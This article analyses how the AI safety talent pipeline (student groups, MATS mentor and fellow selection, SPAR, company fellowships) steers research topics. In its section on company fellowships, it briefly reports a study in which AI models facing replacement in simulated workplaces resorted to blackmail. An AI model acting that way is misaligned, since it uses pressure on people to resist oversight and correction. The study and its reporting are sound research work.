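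The initiative began with the United States because its founders knew American universities best and had limited capacity. Chin has since said it is likely to expand abroad.

### The survey behind the case for groups

Chin and Rodskog support their plan with a 2023 survey in which, they say, involvement in a university group was "the single most common career influence". The survey, by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, had 329 respondents who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to do so. They included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and training organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Respondents answered in their own words (some wrote "my partner") when naming the four influences they considered most important to their current career path.

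| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

University groups come first partly because the team put them all into one category but counted each writer separately. Yudkowsky, Will MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander received 101 mentions between them. Some respondents probably named more than one of the six, so fewer than 101 people named them, but "reading a persuasive author" might well have come first as a single category.

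Bergal also warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruitment, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey's main result in support of such work but does not mention these warnings.

The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when many people came to AI safety through effective altruism. HAIST and Stanford's alignment group only started in spring 2022, so most of the 82 respondents were probably thinking of effective altruism clubs. MATS had barely begun, so it had little chance of scoring well.

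The survey is decent evidence that student clubs changed the careers of some people who went on to work on catastrophic risks. It is weaker evidence that a new AI safety group at, say, Ohio State in 2026 would do the same. Like the reading-group surveys, it can't show whether a club led anyone to choose interpretability over agent foundations.

### What one main funder can influence

Kairos most clearly influences whether groups exist at all. UBC's founders got the idea at a workshop run by the Global Challenges Project, prepared through Kairos's mentoring scheme and paid for dinners with Open Philanthropy's money. Kairos has since taken over the workshops and most of the funding, so two students following the same path today would deal with one organisation at every step. On Kairos's *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, an organiser at a Brazilian university doubts that their group would exist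 without the programme. Kairos chose the quotation, but the claim is plausible for a campus with no earlier group. It would be less plausible at Harvard, where students were already meeting over dinner to discuss existential risk.

Location is open to the same influence now that there is a list of priority universities. Students elsewhere can still apply to Pathfinder, and people from all over the world do, but nobody searches Reddit for applicants at universities that aren't on the list.

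Norms are harder to attribute to Kairos, because groups were copying one another before it existed. The Stanford plan credits organisers at Harvard and Georgia Tech for much of its design. Pathfinder's organisers share a library of dozens of articles on running a group, and its mentors teach the methods that worked for them, so Kairos probably spreads habits faster, including bad ones. It also treats students leaving university for AI safety work as a sign of growing urgency, while calling such moves highly risky. An organiser who passes on the urgency without the warning could give a 19-year-old poor advice.

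Kairos shows little sign of choosing research topics directly. Its *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* has questions about organisers' goals, planned activities and budget, but none about which research areas they favour. The Pathfinder Fellowship accepts groups working on technical safety, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. A club seeking money for a debate tournament about agent foundations would apparently qualify as easily as one seeking it for computing power for interpretability.

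The indirect influence could still be considerable. Applicants must be able to explain the core concerns about AI risk, which favours groups that take catastrophe seriously over the kind many UBC members seem to have wanted. Many mentors have worked at organisations such as Redwood, MATS and METR, which evaluates AI models, and they presumably recommend what they know. Kairos argued in April 2026 that AI safety now had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. If mentors pass that on, some students who would have chosen a research topic will run programmes instead. Kairos, in turn, thanks Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping the strategy" of its new plans.

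Kairos could find out how much Pathfinder influences what group members work on. It already collects goals and budgets from the groups it funds, and it could also ask for their members' project topics. Comparing those topics before and after a group joined Pathfinder would be a start, although the field's interests would also have changed over that time. Groups that fund themselves would be a useful comparison, if Kairos can find enough of them.

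## Choosing the mentors

A student group can only nudge its members towards a topic, but a fellowship comes close to assigning one. It takes people on to work with a particular mentor, and mentors supervise work on topics they know. If a fellowship gives three places to a researcher who works on AI control, three people will probably spend the next few months on AI control. Which three people it picks has much less effect on the balance of topics. A fellowship therefore divides people among research questions most directly by choosing mentors and deciding how many fellows each one gets.

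A fellowship can steer research only so far by choosing mentors, because it has to pick from the researchers who offer to mentor, and some of them give fellows plenty of room to choose a project. Still, a fellow in an interpretability stream will almost certainly do interpretability research, while a student who reads about the subject for a week may not pursue it further.

### MATS's chain of trust

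After its winter 2023–24 round, MATS announced that it would set up an advisory board to help select mentors. At the same time, it announced support for governance mentors and a shift away from interpretability, so it had views about its research mix before the board rated anyone.

For MATS's winter 2024–25 round, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. Its staff were not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they relied on what MATS calls a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, advisers help choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. MATS oversees every step.

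MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisers, cut the list to about 30 and invited them all. Only 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organisations. Availability therefore shaped the final panel as much as MATS's judgement did. If the people in one research area happened to be busier that season, the panel would have had too few of them without anyone intending it.

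Prospective mentors described their field, their experience, the projects they might supervise and how many fellows they wanted. Most advisers focused on applicants in areas they knew. They could score each applicant from 1 to 10, state their confidence in the score, and suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows. They could also add notes and declare conflicts of interest. The median applicant had ratings from four advisers, and all had at least three except one late applicant, who had one.

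MATS then looked mainly at the average ratings, taking confidence and conflicts into account. It generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because staff thought the panel might still have biases. For neglected areas, staff paid special attention to specialists' ratings. The cut-offs depended partly on the number of places, so a 7 that was enough with 80 places might not have been with 50.

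When an applicant has only four ratings, one adviser's rating can change the outcome. If the ratings are 8, 8, 7 and 4, the average is 6.75, and staff must decide whether the applicant's topic adds variety. If the last adviser had given a 6, the average would have been 7.25 and the applicant would normally have got in.

Staff used the advisers' ratings and recommendations to decide how many fellows each mentor should have. For returning mentors, they also used ratings from past fellows and MATS's research managers. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. Staff gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list, but the round still ended up with 77 fellows.

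MATS also made an exception for someone who expressed interest after it had expected to settle its list of mentors, because they were very prominent in the field. The exception is understandable, since a famous mentor attracts good applicants, but an unknown researcher with an unusual agenda would presumably not have had the same chance.

### How the places were divided

MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks. The "agency" track covers agent foundations, along with research on how AI systems might cooperate and how they might learn human values.

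| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 31% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 22% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 10% |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 13% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 23% |

(The applicants in the table add up to 86, one short of the total that MATS gives.)

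Interpretability had the most applicants and by far the lowest acceptance rate. An applicant in oversight and control was about twice as likely to get in.

Governance mentors had a higher acceptance rate than interpretability mentors, but those who got in had fewer fellows each, an average of 1.3 compared with 2.6. If MATS had divided its 77 places in proportion to the mentors who applied in each track, governance would have had five more fellows (13 instead of 8) and interpretability three or four more (21 or 22 instead of 18). MATS published the total number of fellows that applicants wanted but no breakdown by track, so governance mentors may have asked for fewer.

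Oversight, control and evaluations together ended up with about 12 more fellows than a proportional split would have given them. Those extra fellows made up about one in six of the cohort, which gives a rough idea of how much the selection changed. There is no reason to think a proportional split would have been right, since it would only have copied the applicants' interests.

### Whether the advisers favoured their own fields

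Six of the 12 advisers worked on control or red teaming, and only one worked on agent foundations. Oversight and control then had the highest acceptance rate. The advisers may have given higher marks to work like their own. They could have done so honestly, since people often go into a field because they think it matters most, and it would be consistent to apply that belief when rating mentors.

The rest of the panel doesn't fit this explanation as well. Six advisers worked on control and six on some kind of interpretability, yet interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate. Five worked on governance or security and three on topics in the agency track, yet governance and agency had the same acceptance rate. Most advisers listed more than one field, so some of those counted as control researchers may also have been interpretability researchers.

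The gap has other possible explanations. MATS wanted less interpretability, so its staff may have passed over interpretability applicants in the middle band while accepting others with similar ratings. A popular field may attract more applicants with little experience. Advisers who know a field well may be harder to impress, or may think it already has enough people. The numbers are also small, so the gap could be due to chance. If an applicant's field made no difference, a gap at least as wide as the one between 7 out of 24 and 11 out of 18 would still occur about 6% of the time. Chance is somewhat more plausible than that figure suggests, because these are the two most different tracks out of five.

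If MATS kept to its rule of thumb, everyone it turned away had an average rating below 7. That means at least 17 of the 24 interpretability applicants fell below 7, compared with at least 7 of the 18 in oversight and control. This hints that the advisers were less impressed by the interpretability applicants. But the oversight and control applicants could have had equally low ratings if staff picked most of the mentors in that area from the middle band.

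MATS could settle much of this by also publishing, for each track, how many applicants averaged 7 or more and how many it accepted from the band below. Readers could then distinguish the advisers' preferences from the staff's, without MATS revealing who rated whom.

Ratings would still be hard to compare across tracks, because different advisers rated different people. A 7 from a generous control researcher may mean the same as a 5 from a strict theorist. A fellowship could check for this by asking every adviser to rate the same four or five applications, including some from outside their field. This would take each adviser perhaps an extra hour.

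### The argument over anonymous advisers

At first, MATS published only the advisers' fields and the kinds of organisation they came from. One commenter objected that this was too little to judge the panel by. Readers can tell little about an adviser's judgement from the fact that they work on control or have some involvement with a grantmaker. The commenter wanted names, which would also have made particular people accountable for the choices.

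MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. It compared the arrangement to anonymous peer review, where reviewers can be honest without fearing reprisals and readers have to trust the editors, in this case MATS's staff and main funders. The commenter answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great track record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, already did this with the people who recommend its grants. Only a minority had agreed to be named, but the commenter thought even a few names helped.

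There is a good case for keeping individual ratings secret, because alignment is a small field and an adviser who gives someone a 4 may well have to work with them later. The case for hiding who sits on the panel is much weaker. MATS later moved to roughly this position and named ten of the 12 advisers; the other two asked not to be named. The ten include Neel Nanda, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

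Some of the advisers were also mentors, which is clear from their names but not from the summary of their fields. MATS says it disregarded any ratings that advisers gave themselves, but an adviser who wants fellows is still competing for the same 80 places as the people they rate. A stricter rule would bar anyone applying to mentor in a round from advising on that round, but it would exclude many of the best judges of a research area, because they would also make good mentors in it.

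The same ten people advised on the summer 2025 round, and MATS named five more. Two of the new advisors, Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, are known for research on cooperation between AI systems, and another, Ben Garfinkel, for work on governance. These additions seem to have strengthened the panel in the areas where it had the least expertise.

The panel's judgement also matters more than it used to. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022. It accepted about half of the 115 who applied for summer 2025, and 27% for winter 2026.

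### Mentors as the main client

In a 2026 online discussion about measuring what fellowships achieve, someone suggested that MATS fill one round by lottery from its best applicants, then follow both the winners and the losers. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-founder and chief executive, doubted that this would be worth it. One reason he gave was that "Mentors, not fellows, are MATS' main client." MATS doesn't pay its mentors. The best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants, and MATS can't make them take anyone else. According to Kidd, the mentors decide who gets in, and the staff just help.

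MATS's choice of mentors also affects what kind of person gets in, because mentors rank the applicants to their streams after MATS has screened them. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors care more about software engineering and soft skills.

Kidd also said that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. MATS turns away most of the researchers who offer to mentor (its 2024 account reported 87 applications), so the shortage is of mentors whom the advisers rate highly. If the panel sees little promise in an area, that area will appear to lack good mentors, however many people volunteer.

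MATS has good reason to treat mentors as its clients, since the programme could not exist if they stopped volunteering. But this leaves it little leverage over a mentor once the round has started, so most corrections have to wait for the next selection. Kidd said that MATS picks some mentors for diversity in every round, and that it uses fellows' outcomes and feedback when choosing again. Feedback arrives quickly, but Kidd estimated that the most important outcomes, such as new research organisations, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the fellowship. With three rounds a year, MATS will have chosen mentors for at least one more round, and perhaps four, before it knows whether an unusual choice succeeded.

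Applicants whose interests don't match any mentor's have to adapt or go elsewhere. One newcomer to AI wrote that they wanted a mentor who would leave room for open-ended thinking about intelligence. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the newcomer wasn't sure whether to apply.

The current list of streams suggests that this is a common experience for people who prefer theory. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 streams in the empirical track, 12 in policy and governance and six in theory. Four of the six theory streams also appear in the empirical track, so a newcomer who wants to do pure theory has two options, the streams of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical nonprofit, and Richard Ngo, who wrote the 2021 reading list. Streams vary in size, so these counts don't show how many fellows each track will have.

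### SPAR's more open intake

MATS compares prospective mentors with one another because it has a fixed number of expensive places. SPAR is part-time and remote, so adding a project costs it much less, and it mostly needs to decide whether a proposal is good enough.

According to SPAR, mentors typically have at least as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. They propose a project that mentees can finish within one round. It needs a clear theory of change, which is a step-by-step explanation of how the work would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It must also fall within one of SPAR's areas, which include technical safety, policy, strategy, security and biosecurity. A biosecurity project doesn't have to be about AI if it could help against AI-enabled attacks, but SPAR will rarely accept one that needs a laboratory.

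In its call for spring 2026 mentors, SPAR invited any project related to making transformative AI go well, such as work on the welfare of AI systems or the gradual loss of human influence. According to SPAR, the mentors in that round came from organizations as different as Google DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank.

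Once SPAR accepts a project, the mentor is in charge. Mentors write the application questions, and they can take as many mentees as they like or none at all. They commit 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR handles the publicity and administration. Each project is eligible for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs.

SPAR therefore has less control than MATS over how many people work on each topic. If twenty interpretability researchers and two theorists submit acceptable projects, and the interpretability researchers each want four mentees, SPAR's procedure has no obvious step for correcting the imbalance. The mix of topics depends on which researchers have time and which projects attract students. This protects SPAR from the blind spots of a small panel, but makes the programme more likely to follow whatever is already popular.

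SPAR lets professionals, academics and senior graduate students propose any project within its areas, but requires junior graduate students and MATS fellows to stay close to their existing research. This is sensible, because someone who has just learned one method will probably be better at supervising that method than another. The rule also means that MATS's choices can carry over into SPAR, since someone who spent a MATS fellowship on AI control will normally have to propose a SPAR project close to AI control.

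### When the employer supplies the mentors

AI companies now run their own fellowships. Each company's researchers do the mentoring, so nobody has to choose among mentors from rival organisations.

The largest example is probably the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, about as many as MATS had in its winter and summer 2026 cohorts combined. Fellows work for four months on empirical questions that fit the company's research priorities and get about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and help shape it.

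Anthropic's fellows have a real choice of projects, but only among those the company has already selected. In a 2025 advert for someone to run the programme, Anthropic listed the job's duties as collecting proposals from its researchers, getting feedback on them, coordinating the selection of the best and matching fellows to projects.

The current programme covers scalable oversight, robustness and control, mechanistic interpretability, security, model welfare and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. It does not include governance or agent foundations, and these omissions matter because of the programme's size. MATS's entire agency track had ten fellows in winter 2024–25. An independent fellowship can reserve a few more places for theory, but a company that adds dozens of fellows in empirical research will change the field's mix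 much more.

This arrangement has advantages. The company's researchers know which problems come up in advanced models, and they can fund fellows to study them. Anthropic also allows research that reflects badly on its own models. In one project, its fellows put 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces where the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Models from different developers, including Anthropic, resorted to harmful behaviour such as blackmail.

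Still, a company is unlikely to offer projects on every question the public would like studied. A project on whether AI companies should slow down, for example, would need an Anthropic researcher to propose it and colleagues to rank it above the alternatives. Anthropic also benefits from projects that show whether a fellow would make a good employee. More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time, and in 2025 the company said that this and similar programmes had recently led to most of its Alignment Science team's papers and new hires.

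OpenAI started its own pilot fellowship in September 2026. The programme is for outside researchers and has OpenAI mentors and a list of priorities that includes safety evaluations, ethics, robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley alongside people from other programmes. They get a stipend and computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The lack of access probably makes it easier to publish their results and harder to study questions that depend on how the company trains its models.

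Like Anthropic, OpenAI supplies mentors to MATS. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* provisionally lists 18, including Gabriel Wu, who once directed the Harvard student group. Most fellows in this stream will work with one or two mentors on something that fits the mentors' existing research, and sharing a specific interest with a mentor helps more than a broad interest in AI safety. Their work may not differ much from that of a company fellowship. The main difference is that MATS can decide how to divide places between OpenAI's team and everyone else.

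## Choosing the fellows

Mentors decide which applicants join their streams, but in summer 2026 most MATS applicants never reached a mentor. In earlier rounds, each stream reviewed its own applicants, though MATS had begun to add some central review. In summer 2026, MATS first used a language model to score all applicants centrally.

The details come from *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis dated May 2026. It names no author but draws on MATS's internal records of applications and mentors' ratings. Its written summaries sometimes contradict its tables, which are safer to rely on. The official page for the round, MATS's *Summer 2026*, confirms the number of fellows and mentors. It describes several stages of admissions, with interviews, work tests and coding assessments for some applicants, but doesn't mention a formula or automated marking.

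### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more of five tracks. A language model then removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed this first screen.

The second stage removed far more people. The model marked each application against a written rubric, and 804 applicants went on to apply to particular streams. (Other parts of the analysis give higher figures, probably because they include people MATS let through as exceptions.) The streams put 189 people on their ranked lists. MATS offered places to 126 of them and waitlisted the other 63.

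| Track | Applied | Reached the streams | On a stream's list | Got an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 |

Many people chose several tracks, so the table counts them more than once. Almost a third of applicants chose theory, and streams listed 11% of them, compared with 9% of those who chose empirical work. But fewer than half of the listed theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the listed empirical applicants. One likely reason is a shortage of theory places. If so, theory stayed small at MATS because it had few mentors, not because few capable people were interested.

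Streams also saw a language model's advice on each of their applicants. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended 91% of all applicants and 97.7% of those whom streams went on to list. Picking 91% of applicants at random would have caught about 91% of those listed. The model's strong recommendations were more useful, since streams listed 5.9% of the applicants it recommended strongly and 2.1% of those it recommended weakly. That difference may partly reflect streams taking the advice.

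Finally, MATS matched applicants with streams using both sides' rankings, and sent each successful applicant a single offer. Of the 108 people who accepted, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. The matching therefore probably changed what some fellows worked on, though a fellow's fourth choice can be similar in subject to their first.

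### What the formula rewards

For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, MATS combined the model's marks like this:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Relevance was 1.0 for applicants whose experience was directly related to the streams they were interested in, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

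Suppose an applicant, Hanna, gets 80 out of 100 for research skills, 71 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills. Execution and soft skills together give her 35.35 points. Her research skills score adds 40 points if her research was directly relevant, 34 if it was adjacent and 24 if it was distant, for a total of 75.4, 69.4 or 59.4.

So relevance alone can change her score by 16 points, more than she could make up by being a better researcher. With a perfect 100 for research in a distant field, she would score 65.4, less than she would with an 80 in an adjacent field.

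MATS's real scale ran from 0 to 4, where Hanna's three scores would be about 3.0, 2.8 and 2.4. Empirical applicants who applied to streams averaged about 2.5, so a drop from 3.0 to 2.4 could easily cost her a place. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that streams listed 29% of the top fifth of empirical applicants by score, 8% of the next fifth, and 3% or less of each remaining fifth.

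It makes sense to favour relevant experience because a fellowship lasts about 12 weeks, and a mentor with an hour a week to spare can't teach a new field from scratch. Mentors also cared about relevance before there was a formula. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for the summer 2024 round recalls that mentors asked mostly about two closely related projects and showed little interest in software engineering experience.

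But the discount fits poorly with the round's call for applications, in which MATS (2026) welcomed people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook" and wrote that many successful fellows come from fields such as mathematics and physics. A physicist who responded may have lost 40% of their research mark because of their field. People from distant fields are also the most likely to bring a method that nobody in alignment has tried, so discounting their research probably favours questions that alignment researchers already study.

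MATS chose the weights for the five marks in its scoring formula by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tests them on applicants who had reached the streams, comparing those listed by at least one stream with those listed by none. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the formula scores the listed applicant higher 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weighting all five marks equally also gives 67%, so the chosen weights did not measurably improve the result.

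Weights fitted to the streams' actual choices did slightly better, at 71%, though the difference could be chance. They gave mathematics 23% of the total, compared with 7% in MATS's formula, and machine learning engineering nothing, compared with 17.5%. The fit used only 65 listed applicants, and people who are good at machine learning engineering tend to be good at related things, which makes its separate contribution hard to measure. In the same test, MATS's relevance discounts roughly matched what mentors wanted, though this doesn't show that people from distant fields do worse research once they arrive.

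Applicants in policy and technical governance had a different rubric. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, this rubric replaced technical execution with analytical communication, and had separate criteria for the relevance of their research to policy and to technical work.

### Whom the formula missed

MATS advanced some applicants to the streams despite their scores, and their results give some indication of how many suitable applicants the formula alone would have missed. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* covers 118 applicants whom MATS added because the language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream. Streams listed 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who applied to streams.

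Another 14 people advanced for scoring in the top tenth on a coding test, and streams listed five of them. The unnamed analyst calls this a clear success because streams listed none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. But those lowest scorers averaged 0.06 out of 4, while the coding-test group averaged 2.55, slightly above the normal level. The comparison with 19% is fairer, and with so few people the difference could be luck.

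No stream listed any of the other 892 empirical applicants who missed the cut, but hardly any stream looked at them. If mentors would have wanted even 2% of these applicants, the formula made them miss about 18 people.

MATS could test whether its cut-off excludes people mentors want by passing 50 randomly chosen rejected applicants to the streams each round, without saying which ones had been rejected. Applicants in this round applied to between eight and nine streams on average, so each of the 46 streams would read about nine extra applications. If streams listed none of the 50, MATS could trust the cut-off more. If they listed five, it would know that it was turning away people its mentors wanted, and could check whether they came mostly from distant fields.

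### Ranking the risks

The application also asked people to rank a set of AI risks. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes this score as one of three ways to judge whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons".

| Applicants, by risk-ranking score | Average score | Share on a stream's list |
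|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

People in the top fifth were about four times as likely to make a stream's list as people in the bottom fifth. The analysis leaves out the reference ordering, so outsiders can't tell which views earned a high score.

A high score could reflect understanding, since someone who has read widely will know how specialists compare the risks. It could reflect commitment, if people who care a great deal have thought harder about the question. Or the applicant may just agree with whoever wrote the ordering.

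Suppose the reference ranking puts AI systems escaping human control first, and two applicants put AI-assisted coups first instead. One has never come across the argument about losing control, while the other has studied it for a year and thinks it is weak. They get the same score, although the second might be an excellent researcher and a useful critic. Someone who mainly wants a well-paid job in machine learning could learn the expected order in an afternoon.

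The other two measures give little support to the case for commitment. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants listed barely predicted whether a stream would want them, and the length of their involvement predicted it less well than the risk ranking did. But a list of courses is also a poor measure of commitment.

Some applicants may not have given their own views. MATS bars applicants from using language models to write any part of their application unless it's explicitly allowed. Yet an AI-text detector flagged about 22% of applicants' explanations of their risk rankings, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. Detectors make mistakes, especially with people who use AI to tidy their English. But applicants who had a chatbot write their explanation could also have asked it for the ranking.

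It is less clear whether the score itself caused any rejections. The score wasn't part of the empirical formula. The first screen might have used it, but that screen removed only 212 people. Even if all 212 came from the lowest fifth, the streams would have listed about 7% of the remaining applicants in that fifth, still less than half the rate in the highest fifth, so something else must account for much of the gap.

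The tables only partly support the analyst's explanation that low scorers mostly dropped out before the streams saw them. In the whole pool, a listed applicant had a better risk-ranking score than an unlisted one 65% of the time. Among empirical applicants who had reached the streams, the figure was 61%, so much of the link between score and listing remained. Perhaps mentors saw the score, or preferred people whose written answers expressed similar views. The score may also correlate with ordinary research experience. When MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* combined the score with the formula, the prediction improved slightly, but the true improvement could be zero.

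The score may have directly caused few rejections in 2026, but the analyst recommends keeping the question as "a cheap and effective screen". If MATS uses it that way, it will reject some future applicants because of their answers. That would affect the research agenda, because people tend to work on the risks they think are largest.

MATS could test applicants' understanding without rewarding agreement. On its empirical track page, MATS asks that fellows be able to explain why a piece of work reduces risk, not only whether it will lead to a publication. An application could ask for that explanation and for the best argument for prioritizing a risk the applicant didn't rank first. Graders wouldn't need to see the applicant's ranking.

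### References and second attempts

Applicants could name two referees. The 250 applicants who named someone from an AI safety organisation made up 11% of all applicants but 26% of those on a stream's list. Streams listed 19.6% of this group, compared with 7.2% of everyone else.

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* shows that other referees mattered less. Streams listed 11.3% of applicants with a referee from academic AI research, 12.2% of those with one from government or a policy organisation, and 4.4% of those with one from an industry outside AI. In the table, applicants with government referees had a better-than-average chance of being listed, although the written summary describes such referees as a disadvantage.

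A researcher who has supervised an applicant knows things that an application form can't show, so some of this advantage is probably deserved. But it also depends on having already been accepted somewhere. If Hanna's SPAR mentor works at a safety nonprofit, she has the best kind of referee. An equally able student on a campus with no group, who spent the same months in a chemistry lab, would be recommended by a professor nobody at MATS has heard of, and would probably lose marks for relevance too.

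The analyst suggests highlighting for reviewers which applicants have a referee from an AI safety organisation. That would save time, but it would count the same advantage again. Having such a referee predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows only modestly, and other information in the application accounted for most of that link. Reviewers would do better to consider what the referee wrote than where the referee works.

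People who had applied before also did well. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams listed 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, a ratio of 2.4. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%, a ratio of about 1.8, although the two groups had nearly the same average score from the formula. Returning applicants may have gained experience or learned what mentors want to read, or the weaker ones may have given up. In each case, the practical advice for someone MATS has just turned down is to apply again.

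### What different streams want

MATS used one formula for all its empirical streams, but the streams looked for different kinds of applicants. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each mark was associated with being chosen, holding the other marks constant. An estimate of zero means no link, and a negative estimate means that applicants with higher marks were less likely to be chosen.

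| Mark | Interpretability | Evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

The 1.16 for mathematics means that, in interpretability streams, a mark one standard deviation higher went with about three times the odds of being chosen. The table shows that control streams had a slight preference for mathematics, although the analyst writes that they counted it heavily against people.

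These estimates are rough because each group of streams listed between 41 and 60 people, some with incomplete marks. The negative figure for soft skills in evaluations is especially hard to interpret, since evaluation teams may not care about communication, or the language model may have judged it badly from written material. The large figure for mathematics in interpretability is more convincing, because the work often involves linear algebra.

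Interpretability streams seem to value mathematics above everything else, yet it made up only 7% of the formula that decided whether they would see an applicant. Raising a mathematics mark from 50 to 100 added 3.5 points to the total, while the same improvement in machine learning engineering added almost 9.

The analyst proposes giving reviewers an extra advisory score for each family of streams. That would help mentors sort the applications they receive, but it would come too late for a mathematician whom the general formula had already removed. MATS could instead calculate three scores at the second stage and advance applicants who did well on any one of them.

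Individual streams varied even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the formula's scores with the order in which 25 streams ranked their chosen applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60, where a stream tended to prefer its lower scorers, to +0.88, where it nearly followed the formula. Seven of the 25 correlations were negative. Most of these streams ranked ten people or fewer, so chance could produce much of that spread.

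### The coding test

The best-known finding in the analysis is about CodeSignal, a commercial coding test that MATS used in three earlier rounds, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. People who did well on it were more likely to get in, and a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the round.

Fellows' scores on the CodeSignal test barely predicted how mentors later rated them. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three rounds. The analyst concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

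Giving coding ability less weight in selection seems right, but the evidence doesn't justify ignoring it. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, most of whom could code reasonably well. Someone who can't write a working program might still do badly in a control stream, and these ratings could not show that.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of coding skill. The weaker coders among the fellows are likely to be unusually good at something else, because they had to make up for their coding scores to be admitted. This might explain why better coders got somewhat lower ratings for "mission alignment" in all three rounds. A coding test makes sense as a minimum standard, with no extra credit for scores far above it.

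MATS has kept a coding assessment. Empirical applicants for the winter 2027 round who reach that stage spend three to five hours on it, according to MATS, and may also take a test of research taste. All applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test with the initial application.

An earlier test of research taste, which asked applicants to assess a made-up research direction, looked promising. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that streams listed 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The grades had almost no correlation with the formula, so the test seems to measure something the formula leaves out.

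It is also easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and on average they scored about as high as the honest applicants with the top grade. Streams listed only three of them, but that depended on catching them, which will get harder as models improve. A short live conversation about the applicant's answers would help.

### How much an application can predict

Even taken together, the information in an application predicts fellows' performance poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates that it accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the same three rounds. The true figures are probably lower, because each estimate comes from fewer than 70 fellows and the last two used at least seven pieces of information about each fellow. With so few people, seven random numbers per fellow would appear to explain roughly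 a tenth of the variation.

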